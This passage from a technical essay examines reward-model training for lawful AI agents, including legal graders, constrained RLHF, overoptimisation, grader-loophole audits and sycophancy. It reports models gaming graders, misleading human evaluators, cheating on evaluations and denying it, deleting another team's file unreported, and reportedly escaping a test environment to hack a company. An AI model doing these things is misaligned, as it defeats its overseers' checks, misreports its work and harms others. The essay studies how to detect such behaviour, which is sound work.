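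A language model labelled all of these pairs, so the gains measure agreement with that model rather than with lawyers. A legal grader still needs this skill, because an agent that doesn't know whether a customer has objected to marketing should say so rather than assume that the customer hasn't.

Length can distort either kind of grader. Franzone and colleagues found that the common method of scoring an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its words favours short answers, because each extra word lowers the total. They corrected for this by dividing the total by the answer's length and balancing the lengths in the training data. In Huang and colleagues' pairs, the better answers were on average a third longer, which could teach a grader to favour long answers. A developer should check how strongly a grader's scores depend on length before training against them, because a policy can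 lengthen its answers much more easily than it can improve their legal merit.

### Marks, thresholds and judges

Picking the better of two answers is easier than judging whether either is good enough. *LegalRewardBench* tests only the comparison, but a developer who wants to forbid unlawful acts needs a threshold for what is acceptable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked other language models' papers for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Although GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave GPT-4.1's paper 88 out of 100, while the human committee gave that paper 37.

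GPT-4o, an old model, picks the better answer in nearly four out of five of Huang and colleagues' pairs when it has a reference answer. A grader can evidently rank answers fairly well while scoring all of them far too generously. Results with newer models are mixed. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a language model could replace individual human graders of answers to German legal problems. The model passed for a given grader if its marks were close enough to the other graders' marks, relative to how close that grader's own marks were. In one set of comparisons with five graders, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed for three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for one. Most of these tests used fewer than 20 answers per grader.

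A reward model can also match a lawyer's marks without matching a judge's decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law students had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran could not find a prompt that made the model decide more like a judge.

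University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes a second experiment in which models and judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner suggested that models learn the "official story" from published opinions, which give the formal reasons for a decision but not always the real ones.

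Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants the legal reward to measure. Such a grader would predict judges' decisions poorly in cases where sympathy matters, but leaving sympathy out is probably an advantage when the reward is used to guide an agent's conduct. The shop's agent, for example, should not publish a false discount in the hope that a judge will feel sorry for a small family business.

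### Training policies on legal scores

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, went on from grading legal answers to training a policy to write better ones. With the help of legal experts, they divided the quality of a Chinese legal answer into three dimensions:

- **Style** is how closely the writing resembles real court judgments. A program compares features such as legal vocabulary and sentence length with those of 1,000 judgments.
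- **Element** is whether the answer deals properly with the parties, facts, statutes and decision. A language model scores each from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward.
- **Chain** is whether the reasoning steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition. A program checks this when the task prescribes the steps, and a language model does so otherwise.

These rubrics often give the same score to answers of different quality, so a policy learns nothing from comparing them. Cai and colleagues therefore had five small language models answer each question, paired the answers, and used the rubric scores to decide which answer in each pair was better. They then fitted a separate reward model for each dimension with the Bradley–Terry formula. These reward models give finer scores than the rubrics and need no reference answer.

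The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, trained it to imitate good answers, and then trained it further using GRPO, with rewards from either a fixed rule or the matching reward model. The fixed rule rewarded a correct final result for Element and Chain, and overlap with a reference text for Style.

| Dimension | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO with a fixed rule | After GRPO with a reward model |
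|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 3.08 | 7.32 | 8.43 | 8.54 |
| Element (%) | 57.78 | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 |
| Chain (%) | 53.55 | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 |

The Element reward model made the clearest difference, adding six points to the score from imitation, with the largest gains in predicting the length of criminal sentences and calculating sums of money. The gain on Chain was only 0.4 points on 1,000 test cases, which could be chance. The Style score rose most in total, but it reveals little about legal merit, because a false statement of law can match the reference judgments' average of about 65 characters per sentence as well as a true one can.

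Cai and colleagues optimised each dimension separately, so they did not show that one policy can improve on all three at once. They tried to merge the three reward models into one by adding up the changes that training had made to each. The merged model was nearly as good as the specialist at choosing answers on Element, but on Style its accuracy fell from 82% to 70%.

Nigam and colleagues asked their Indian model to predict whether the Supreme Court would accept an appeal and to explain why. The model did worse after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. They measured the explanations mainly by their overlap with ones people had written. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.50 after imitation and 0.19 after reinforcement learning with PPO. Its summaries of judgments also got slightly worse.

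Nigam and colleagues list several possible causes, including a weak starting model and a reward model that missed the finer points of legal reasoning. The design of the reward was probably a major cause. It gave 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the explanation. After training, the model sometimes invented precedents and facts, including a ruling on the right to privacy that the court had never made. The *LexReward* results fit this explanation, since rewarding only the final result left most of the reasoning scores no better than imitation had, while rewarding the contents of the answer improved them.

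Like the tests of the compliance-trained models, these experiments all measure legal answers or decisions about other people's conduct, not whether an agent's own acts are lawful. When an agent acts for itself, training has to balance the legal score against a score for completing the task.

### Combining legality with usefulness

The simplest way to combine the two scores is a weighted sum:

total = usefulness − w × illegality

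The developer chooses the weight w once and keeps it. With a hard constraint, the developer instead rules out every output whose illegality exceeds a threshold, however useful it is, and maximises usefulness among the rest.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) developed a compromise that adjusts the weight during training. The method was designed for harm in general, but it carries over to law. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe based on 14 kinds of harm. They agreed with one another more often on the separate questions (69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

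Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a "cost model" on the judgements of harm. The cost model learned from both the comparisons and the safe or unsafe marks, so that unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below. An ordinary reward model has no such dividing line. If a lawyer marked both of the shopkeeper's draft letters as unlawful, the cost model should score both above zero, even if one is clearly less bad.

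During training, the weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, follows the policy's behaviour:

new weight = old weight + step size × (average cost − limit)

The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the policy is safely under it, but it never goes below zero. Alpaca-7B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. Dai and colleagues reduced that share to 2.45% in three rounds of training. Before each of the last two rounds, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts that still produced harmful answers.

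They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjusted multiplier. A fixed weight could in principle do as well if the developer chose the right one, so the main benefit of adjustment is that it searches for that weight during training.

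Chatbot experiments may understate how hard the problem is for legal conduct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), ordinary PPO with a reward for helpfulness alone produced a more harmless answer than the starting model in 60.7% of comparisons. *Safe RLHF* reached 76.5% and the paper's new method 82.1%, and both were also more helpful than ordinary PPO. Helpful chatbot answers tend to be harmless too, but with a false discount the two goals conflict because the false figure attracts the customers.

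### Limits on the average and on each act

Dai and colleagues wanted a hard constraint on every answer, but found it too difficult to guarantee and limited the average harm score instead. With an average, very safe acts can offset unlawful ones. If nine lawful advertisements score −1 each and one unlawful advertisement scores +9, the average is zero and the policy meets a limit of zero. Scoring each lawful act 0 and each unlawful act 1 prevents this offsetting, since a limit of 0.01 then means that at most 1% of acts may be unlawful. An agent that publishes a million advertisements could still publish 10,000 unlawful ones within that limit.

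Later researchers tightened different parts of the method. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to each training example instead of the average, but in supervised training, not reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes training a model under a deliberately strict limit, then running a separate statistical safety test on the finished model. This leaves some margin in case the training data is unrepresentative by chance, but the test still relies on a cost model to identify correctly what is unsafe.

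An adjusted multiplier can also let a policy break the limit for a while before the weight rises enough to prevent it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that keeps every policy used in training within the limits. This matters mainly if the shop's agent learns by sending real emails rather than by practising on invented customers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model is writing, without changing the model's parameters. That could be useful when the law changes, because the developer could replace the legal score without retraining the policy.

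Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, returned to a fixed penalty but applied it only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. They proved that a large enough penalty keeps the excess small. If usefulness runs from 0 to 10 and the developer will accept an excess of 0.01, a penalty weight of 1,000 is enough. They used a more moderate weight in their experiments. The guarantee covers the cost model's score, so it is only as reliable as that score.

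Pandit and colleagues also found a flaw in how *Safe RLHF* trains its cost model. Comparing two safe answers forces the model to give one of them a higher cost, and enough of these comparisons can push a safe answer's score into the unsafe range. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five safe or unsafe labels, so the comparisons can easily outweigh the labels. In one of their examples, the cost model gave a clearly unsafe score of 0.70 to a reply that refused to help somebody get information from government databases and called the idea dangerous and unethical.

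Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model only on safe or unsafe labels, and human evaluators preferred the resulting policy in about 60% of comparisons. Such labels suit legal feedback because courts normally decide whether conduct was lawful and do not rank lawful acts. However, Pandit and colleagues marked as unsafe any content that could assist wrongdoing, whatever the user intended. A legal grader that did the same would mark much lawful advice as unlawful, such as an explanation of how tax fraud works.

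### When a penalty works as a price

Whatever method sets the weight, it multiplies a score that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that the false "40% off" advertisement is worth 2 points of usefulness to the shop and that refusing to write anything is worth 0. The penalty for an unlawful advertisement is 10, but the grader recognises the violation only 15% of the time. The average score is

2 − 0.15 × 10 = +0.5

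Training therefore favours the false advertisement over a refusal. The policy produces the advertisement many times, receives the full 2 points 85% of the time, and becomes more likely to produce it again. This can happen without the policy representing the penalty or calculating its probability.

The economist Gary Becker analysed human offenders in similar terms in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, a person commits an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. The expected punishment depends on its severity and the chance of conviction, so a state that catches few offenders can compensate with heavier fines. By the same reasoning, the developer needs a penalty above 2/0.15, or about 13.3.

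Raising the penalty makes the policy refuse more lawful requests if the grader wrongly flags some lawful acts. If it flags 5% of them, a penalty of 13.4 lowers the average score of lawful acts by 0.05 × 13.4 = 0.67 points. Refusing scores 0, so the policy will refuse any lawful request worth less than 0.67 points.

| Penalty | False advertisement worth 2 | Lawful request worth 1 | Lawful request worth 0.5 |
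|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 13.4 | −0.01 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The table also shows why it helps to give the policy a good lawful alternative. If an honest "25% off" advertisement is worth 1 point, it beats the false one once the penalty exceeds 10. The developer needs the full penalty of 13.3 only when the honest version is worth so little that the policy is effectively choosing between the false advertisement and none at all.

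For that harder case, the smallest penalty that deters the violation takes this much from each lawful act:

loss per lawful act = gain from the violation × false-alarm rate / detection rate

Here that is 2 × 0.05/0.15, or 0.67. The formula doesn't include the penalty, so no choice of penalty can both deter the violation and spare the lawful requests worth less than 0.67. Doing both requires a better grader. If the grader recognised 60% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of lawful acts, the loss would fall to about 0.03. If it was right 77% of the time about both kinds of act, roughly the accuracy of the best compliance-trained model on its own GDPR cases, the loss would still be 0.60.

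Some developers might prefer to give no points for usefulness when the grader flags an act, but this is weaker than a penalty of 10. The false advertisement would still average 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points, while an honest one worth 1 would average 0.95. The grader would have to catch more than half of the false advertisements for the honest one to score better.

An adjusted multiplier doesn't solve the problem either, because it responds to what the grader flags rather than to actual violations. If the grader detects 15% of violations and has no false alarms, a 1% limit on flagged acts allows nearly 7% of acts to be unlawful. If the grader flags 5% of lawful acts, a policy that carries out every request lawfully will still exceed the limit. The multiplier will then keep rising, and if false alarms are equally common for every kind of request, the policy can meet the limit only by refusing at least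 four out of five requests.

### Prices, sanctions and better detection

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices, which people pay to do something the law allows, such as parking at a meter, from sanctions, which the law imposes on people for doing something it forbids. He advised lawmakers to use prices when they can measure the harm an activity causes but don't know how much of it people should do, and sanctions when they know what conduct to forbid but can't easily measure the harm.

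The German pricing rule draws a clear line, so it suits a sanction, which is a penalty that jumps when the line is crossed. If the jump is large enough, its exact size hardly affects what people do. An unreliable grader shrinks the jump. With a penalty of 13.4, an unlawful act loses 2.01 points on average and a lawful one loses 0.67, a difference of only 1.34. The developer meant to forbid the false discount, but training can still favor it when it earns more than 1.34 points of extra reward.

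Language models sometimes treat a stated penalty as a price when giving advice, too. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether a party should break a contract when doing so would be profitable. On average, the models recommended breach 8.9 percentage points more often if the contract contained a liquidated damages clause, which fixes in advance the sum owed for a breach. Without such a clause, the rate varied widely between models, with one recommending breach 3.9% of the time and another every time.

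Many economists defend breaking an unprofitable contract and paying damages, so advising this is not clearly wrong, but nobody makes the same argument for lying to customers about a discount. A developer writing instructions for an agent would probably do better to forbid false discounts than to list the fine for them.

One practical way for the shop's developer to make the penalty work as a sanction is to have lawyers review the acts that the grader flags before the penalty applies. If 40 of 1,000 advertisements are unlawful, the grader in the example will flag 6 of those and 48 lawful ones. By reading these 54, the lawyers could clear nearly all the false alarms, and the developer could then set a high penalty without teaching the policy to refuse lawful work.

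Review does not catch the 34 unlawful advertisements that the grader missed. The grader needs better evidence to catch those. If it has only the text of the advertisement, "40% off" looks the same whether or not it is true. With the shop's price history, a program can check the 30-day rule almost perfectly, and a penalty slightly above 2 will deter the violation. For standards that no program can check, detection will stay incomplete, and misses are unlikely to be random. If the grader always misses a particular kind of violation, no penalty will deter a policy that learns to exploit the gap.

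## When a model learns to look lawful to its grader

Suppose the grader for the shop's advertisements tends to approve a false discount if a footnote cites the Price Indication Directive. Training will then produce more footnotes and higher scores, but a court with the price history would still find the advertisements unlawful. The problem here is the grader's error, whereas in cases of compliance in wording only, the grader may apply the rule correctly and the rule itself leaves a gap.

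### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy trains harder against an imperfect score. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, optimised policies against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model.

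They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose own score is set at 0. The number α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the grader's errors eat into the gain. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so an example is easy to work out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a shopkeeper who lets a reward model choose among drafts of a letter would get:

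| Drafts to choose from | 1 | 4 | 12 | 100 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain in quality | 0 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Choosing from 1,400 answers eliminates the gain, although the reward model's score is highest at that number. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

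The fall in the true score is more informative than its levelling-off. If a reward model's score were the true score plus ordinary random noise, some effort would go into selecting lucky errors, but the true score would still rise with the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the errors must have been more harmful than random noise. In a legal grader, occasional mistakes mostly waste effort, while a consistent blind spot can make the policy behave worse than it did before training.

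Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. They warned that this result about the penalty might depend on their training settings.

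Later work extended the curve to other methods and to the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified model they proved that

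gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, then 500 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.7σ, and 50,000 allow 4.8σ. A hundred times as many labels from lawyers would raise the ceiling by less than a third. The formula also suggests allowing a KL divergence of roughly ln(pM), since going further risks over-optimisation. Nobody knows p for real legal prompts, so this is better as a guide to proportions than as a setting.

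Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. They selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy.

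The warning sign of over-optimisation is a reward that keeps rising while a better judge's marks do not. A developer could keep some lawyers' labels out of the training data, have those lawyers mark a sample of the policy's current outputs at regular intervals, and stop training when their marks level off. The gold-model experiments support this remedy, because the policy in them was better at its peak than after further training.

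### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

The reward models in those experiments started out with some idea of quality. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a reward that took no account of whether the answer was right:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

They measured each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped the value at three. They used this reward to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 476 yes-or-no questions from 16 LegalBench tasks, on subjects such as hearsay, contract clauses and judicial ethics. They instructed the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". After training, they tested it on 320 other questions.

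| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, because the model answered 10.9% of the questions and got 65.7% of those right, which is 7.2% of the total. The 65.7% covers only about 35 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be between 49% and 79%, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability and merely stopped using it. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the model answered five after training and got one right. The model also had little measurable ability to lose, because guessing would have scored 50%.

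The researchers limited every response to 256 tokens in both training and testing. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, far more than fits in 256 tokens. Responses grew from an average of 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. Because the answer was supposed to come last, the limit probably cut off many responses before they reached it.

Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the policy learned to avoid committing itself or the limit cut off answers it would otherwise have given. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question, but they leave that to future work. They do offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under this reward, but the proof depends heavily on the reward's design. The reward ignores the answer, so omitting it doesn't lower the score. And since an answer line normally ends the response,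 a policy that delayed that line could keep earning points for length, which would leave no room for the answer even if the policy had not learned to avoid giving one.

Few developers would choose a reward this crude, and the experiment used one model, one training run and one set of weights, so it can't show how often legal models fail in this way. It does show how the failure can happen. Training increases whatever the score counts and can destroy something essential that the score leaves out. Less crude rewards can include the same elements, as Cai and colleagues' Style score for Chinese legal writing does.

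Accuracy on the set of 84 questions had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The logged KL divergence was only 0.007 at that point, so a developer who watched that alone would have seen little cause for concern. Sahoo and Shenk had also built a score to detect lawyerly surface features, but it depended mostly on length and was close to its maximum for almost every response. A useful monitor has to measure something that the reward does not, such as the share of responses that give an answer.

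Their citation check failed too. It accepted any case name in which each party's name had at least three letters, and all 12 case names it extracted from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions passed. One of them, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Another, "Shoe v. Washington", was probably a shortened form of *International Shoe*, a real Supreme Court case. Distinguishing real cases from invented ones requires looking them up in a case database.

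Sahoo and Shenk suggest counting only citations that a database confirms, putting the answer first, capping the reward for length, and rewarding correct answers. The reward for correct answers would need to be large. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their reward, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct answer would have to earn more than 2 points before a short one could score as well. They did not test any of these remedies. The closest evidence is that Cai and colleagues improved results by rewarding the contents of an answer.

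### Auditing the grader before training

A developer can look for a grader's flaws before training begins, but a long list of them is little help without some idea of which ones the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They used mathematics problems, with language models grading each answer against a reference answer. Some of these graders accept responses with no content, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:".

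For each of 14 such tricks, the researchers measured how often the grader wrongly accepted it and how often the starting policy produced it. They multiplied these two rates together, then by the 256 responses in each training step, to get the expected number of undeserved rewards per step, which they call the trick's exposure.

An invented example for the shop's advertisements shows why both rates matter:

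| Trick | Share of drafts with it | Grader wrongly approves | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote citing the directive | 2% | 45% | 2.3 |
| Made-up approval by a regulator | 0.2% | 90% | 0.5 |

The policy writes the footnote ten times as often as the made-up approval, so training has many more chances to reinforce the footnote. A test of the grader alone wouldn't measure that frequency, so the made-up approval would look like the worse flaw.

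The starting policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, used the 14 tricks in only 19 of nearly 175,000 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of them to a round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. The policy came to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders between them. In all 12, the trick it exploited first had the highest exposure. That trick was the one the grader accepted most often in six of the 12 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in two.

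The grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be fooled. One grader with 97.9% accuracy was fooled in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was fooled in one of three. High accuracy on a benchmark of legal answers is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. On a hard problem, a response that uses the trick may be the only one in its GRPO group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it more strongly. The same would probably happen with hard legal questions, where a developer most needs the grader to be right.

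Blocking individual tricks did not work well. In each of four further runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one trick. In two runs they blocked the trick the grader accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same trick as before. In the other two they blocked the trick the policy had exploited before, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy switched to another. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited trick in three of the four runs.

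Using a more robust grader worked better. The grader xVerify accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Larger or newer graders are not necessarily this robust. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each trick on at most 1.5%.

The main weakness of the evidence is that Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks, replacing about a quarter of the imitation examples with them. In six extra runs, they planted only two tricks, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and in every run exposure again predicted which one the model would exploit first. Exposure does not predict which trick the model will exploit next. In several runs, a second trick that the grader accepted more often later took over, so a developer should repeat the audit during training.

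An audit for a legal grader would also be harder to write, because a misleading legal argument is harder to recognise than "{" and can take many forms, which lawyers would have to think of. They could begin by reading the starting policy's highest-scoring outputs, since training can't reward a trick that the policy never produces.

### Convincing a human grader

Replacing the automatic grader with people changes which mistakes training can exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how often human evaluators misjudged a model's answers before and after training. On question answering, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, with a task-specific reward, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. The model had become more persuasive but no better at the task, and evaluators more often said they were completely certain that a wrong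 argument was right. They also approved more incorrect programs, though with less confidence.

The researchers also optimised models against the true reward instead of an imperfect one. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is the best evidence for fixing the problem by making the score depend on facts that a persuasive answer can't change, such as the shop's price history.

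The developer can also give the same outputs to two groups of lawyers, one with the full file and one without. If approval rises during training only in the group without the file, the model is getting better at persuading lawyers but no better at following the law. The 2024 experiments did not involve legal questions, and lawyers may be harder to mislead in their own field. But lawyers who label thousands of outputs for a developer will work quickly, often without the records that a court would demand.

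### Agreeing with the user

The attorneys general's complaint about sycophancy concerned vulnerable people, but the same habit of agreeing with the user also matters in ordinary legal work. Suppose the model tells the shop's owner that "40% off" is unlawful in Germany, and the owner replies that it must be fine because a competitor does it. If the model then agrees, it has changed its legal opinion even though the owner's reply contained nothing relevant to the law.

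Current models still do this. According to BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), researchers from UNESCO and University College London found that users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established scientific facts. In the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский reports that Stanford University researchers tracked the known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had grown.

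A developer of legal AI that checks only for invented cases may therefore miss a growing problem while guarding against a shrinking one. This applies to released models, though, and a new round of training that rewards citations could bring invented cases back.

To test for sycophancy, a developer can ask a model the same legal question three times with identical facts. In the first version the owner has no opinion, in the second he is sure the advertisement is lawful, and in the third he is sure it is not. Any change in the verdict is a warning sign. The test should also include owners who supply a relevant new fact, such as proof that the price never dropped to 80, because otherwise a model that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score.

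The obvious remedy is to take labels from lawyers who see the facts but not the user's opinion, and to reward the model for reaching the same verdict in all three versions. The experiment with the true reward offers some indirect support for this. A score that depended on correctness produced less misleading output, but the experiment concerned wrong answers in general rather than sycophancy specifically.

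### When the model reports on its own conduct

Lawyers and officials may have to judge an agent's conduct from the agent's own account of it. If a regulator asks whether the agent checked for customers' objections before sending marketing emails, the agent can plausibly answer yes even if it didn't.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that such answers are unreliable. The institute gave five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic a set of cybersecurity tasks. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or taking an action the rules explicitly prohibit. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview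 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news article by 茄子. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds, because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. It also cautions that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps catch cheating, but it also misses some. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems whose correct answers appeared in the prompt, disguised as problem numbers. The models learned to copy the number while writing what looked like ordinary working. A legal dataset could have the same flaw if, for example, the name of each case file revealed the expected verdict.

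To detect the copying, Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer at once. A model that copies can answer correctly almost from the start, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning first. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. In one mathematics test their method scored close to 1, against about 0.7 for a large language model that read the full reasoning. On a similar programming test, their method scored about 0.6 and the language model less than 0.1. The models tested were fairly small, and the researchers had planted the loopholes. The method also fails when a model writes no reasoning.

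An official usually can't run this test, because it requires control of the model and its reward, but can ask for records that the agent did not write, such as the mail server's log, the customer list with the date of each objection, and the shop's price history. A developer can use the same records to score training runs, since rewarding the agent's own summary will train it to write good summaries rather than to act lawfully.

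Telling a model not to cheat usually helps a good deal, but not always. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a trial of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of successful attempts involved it. A strict prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under such instructions, and the cheating that remained shifted from web searches to probing the test system. A developer who adds "obey the law" to an agent's instructions should therefore measure the effect on that particular model and look for new kinds of violations as well as the old ones.

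### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines results from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report on it, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

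| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter when a developer chooses a model to train further, and they show that a capable agent need not cheat often. The rates are specific to these scenarios, though. OpenAI's earlier models cheated in more than a tenth of attempts on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, which had different rules and temptations.

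The test does not measure legality. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. That is bad work, but probably not a crime. Conversely, an agent that publishes a false discount because the shop told it to has followed its instructions and might not be counted as cheating.

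Cheating on an evaluation sometimes overlaps with breaking the law. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A person who did that could well face prosecution.

A legal version of such a test could borrow a method from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which plants detectable shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can record when an agent takes one. For the shop's agent, the shortcut might be a second customer list without the column that records objections to marketing. Sending to that list would reach more people and look like a success in the agent's report, but the mail log would show which customers received the email despite having objected.

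## When a model obeys the wording and defeats the purpose

Suppose the shop's agent trains against a program that checks the German 30-day pricing rule using the full price history. The grinder normally sells for 100. The agent lists it at 160 for 31 days, while hardly anyone buys one, then returns to 100 and advertises "Was 160, now 100". The lowest price in the previous 30 days was 160, so the program approves the advertisement. The program has applied the rule correctly, but the rule is meant to stop shops from raising a price so that they can advertise a cut.

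A loophole is conduct that meets the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Unlike a grader's error, a loophole can't be fixed with better evidence, and a more accurate check may even make loopholes more likely. Once plain violations no longer earn reward, training will reinforce whatever high-reward conduct the wording still permits.

### Loopholes in simulated rules

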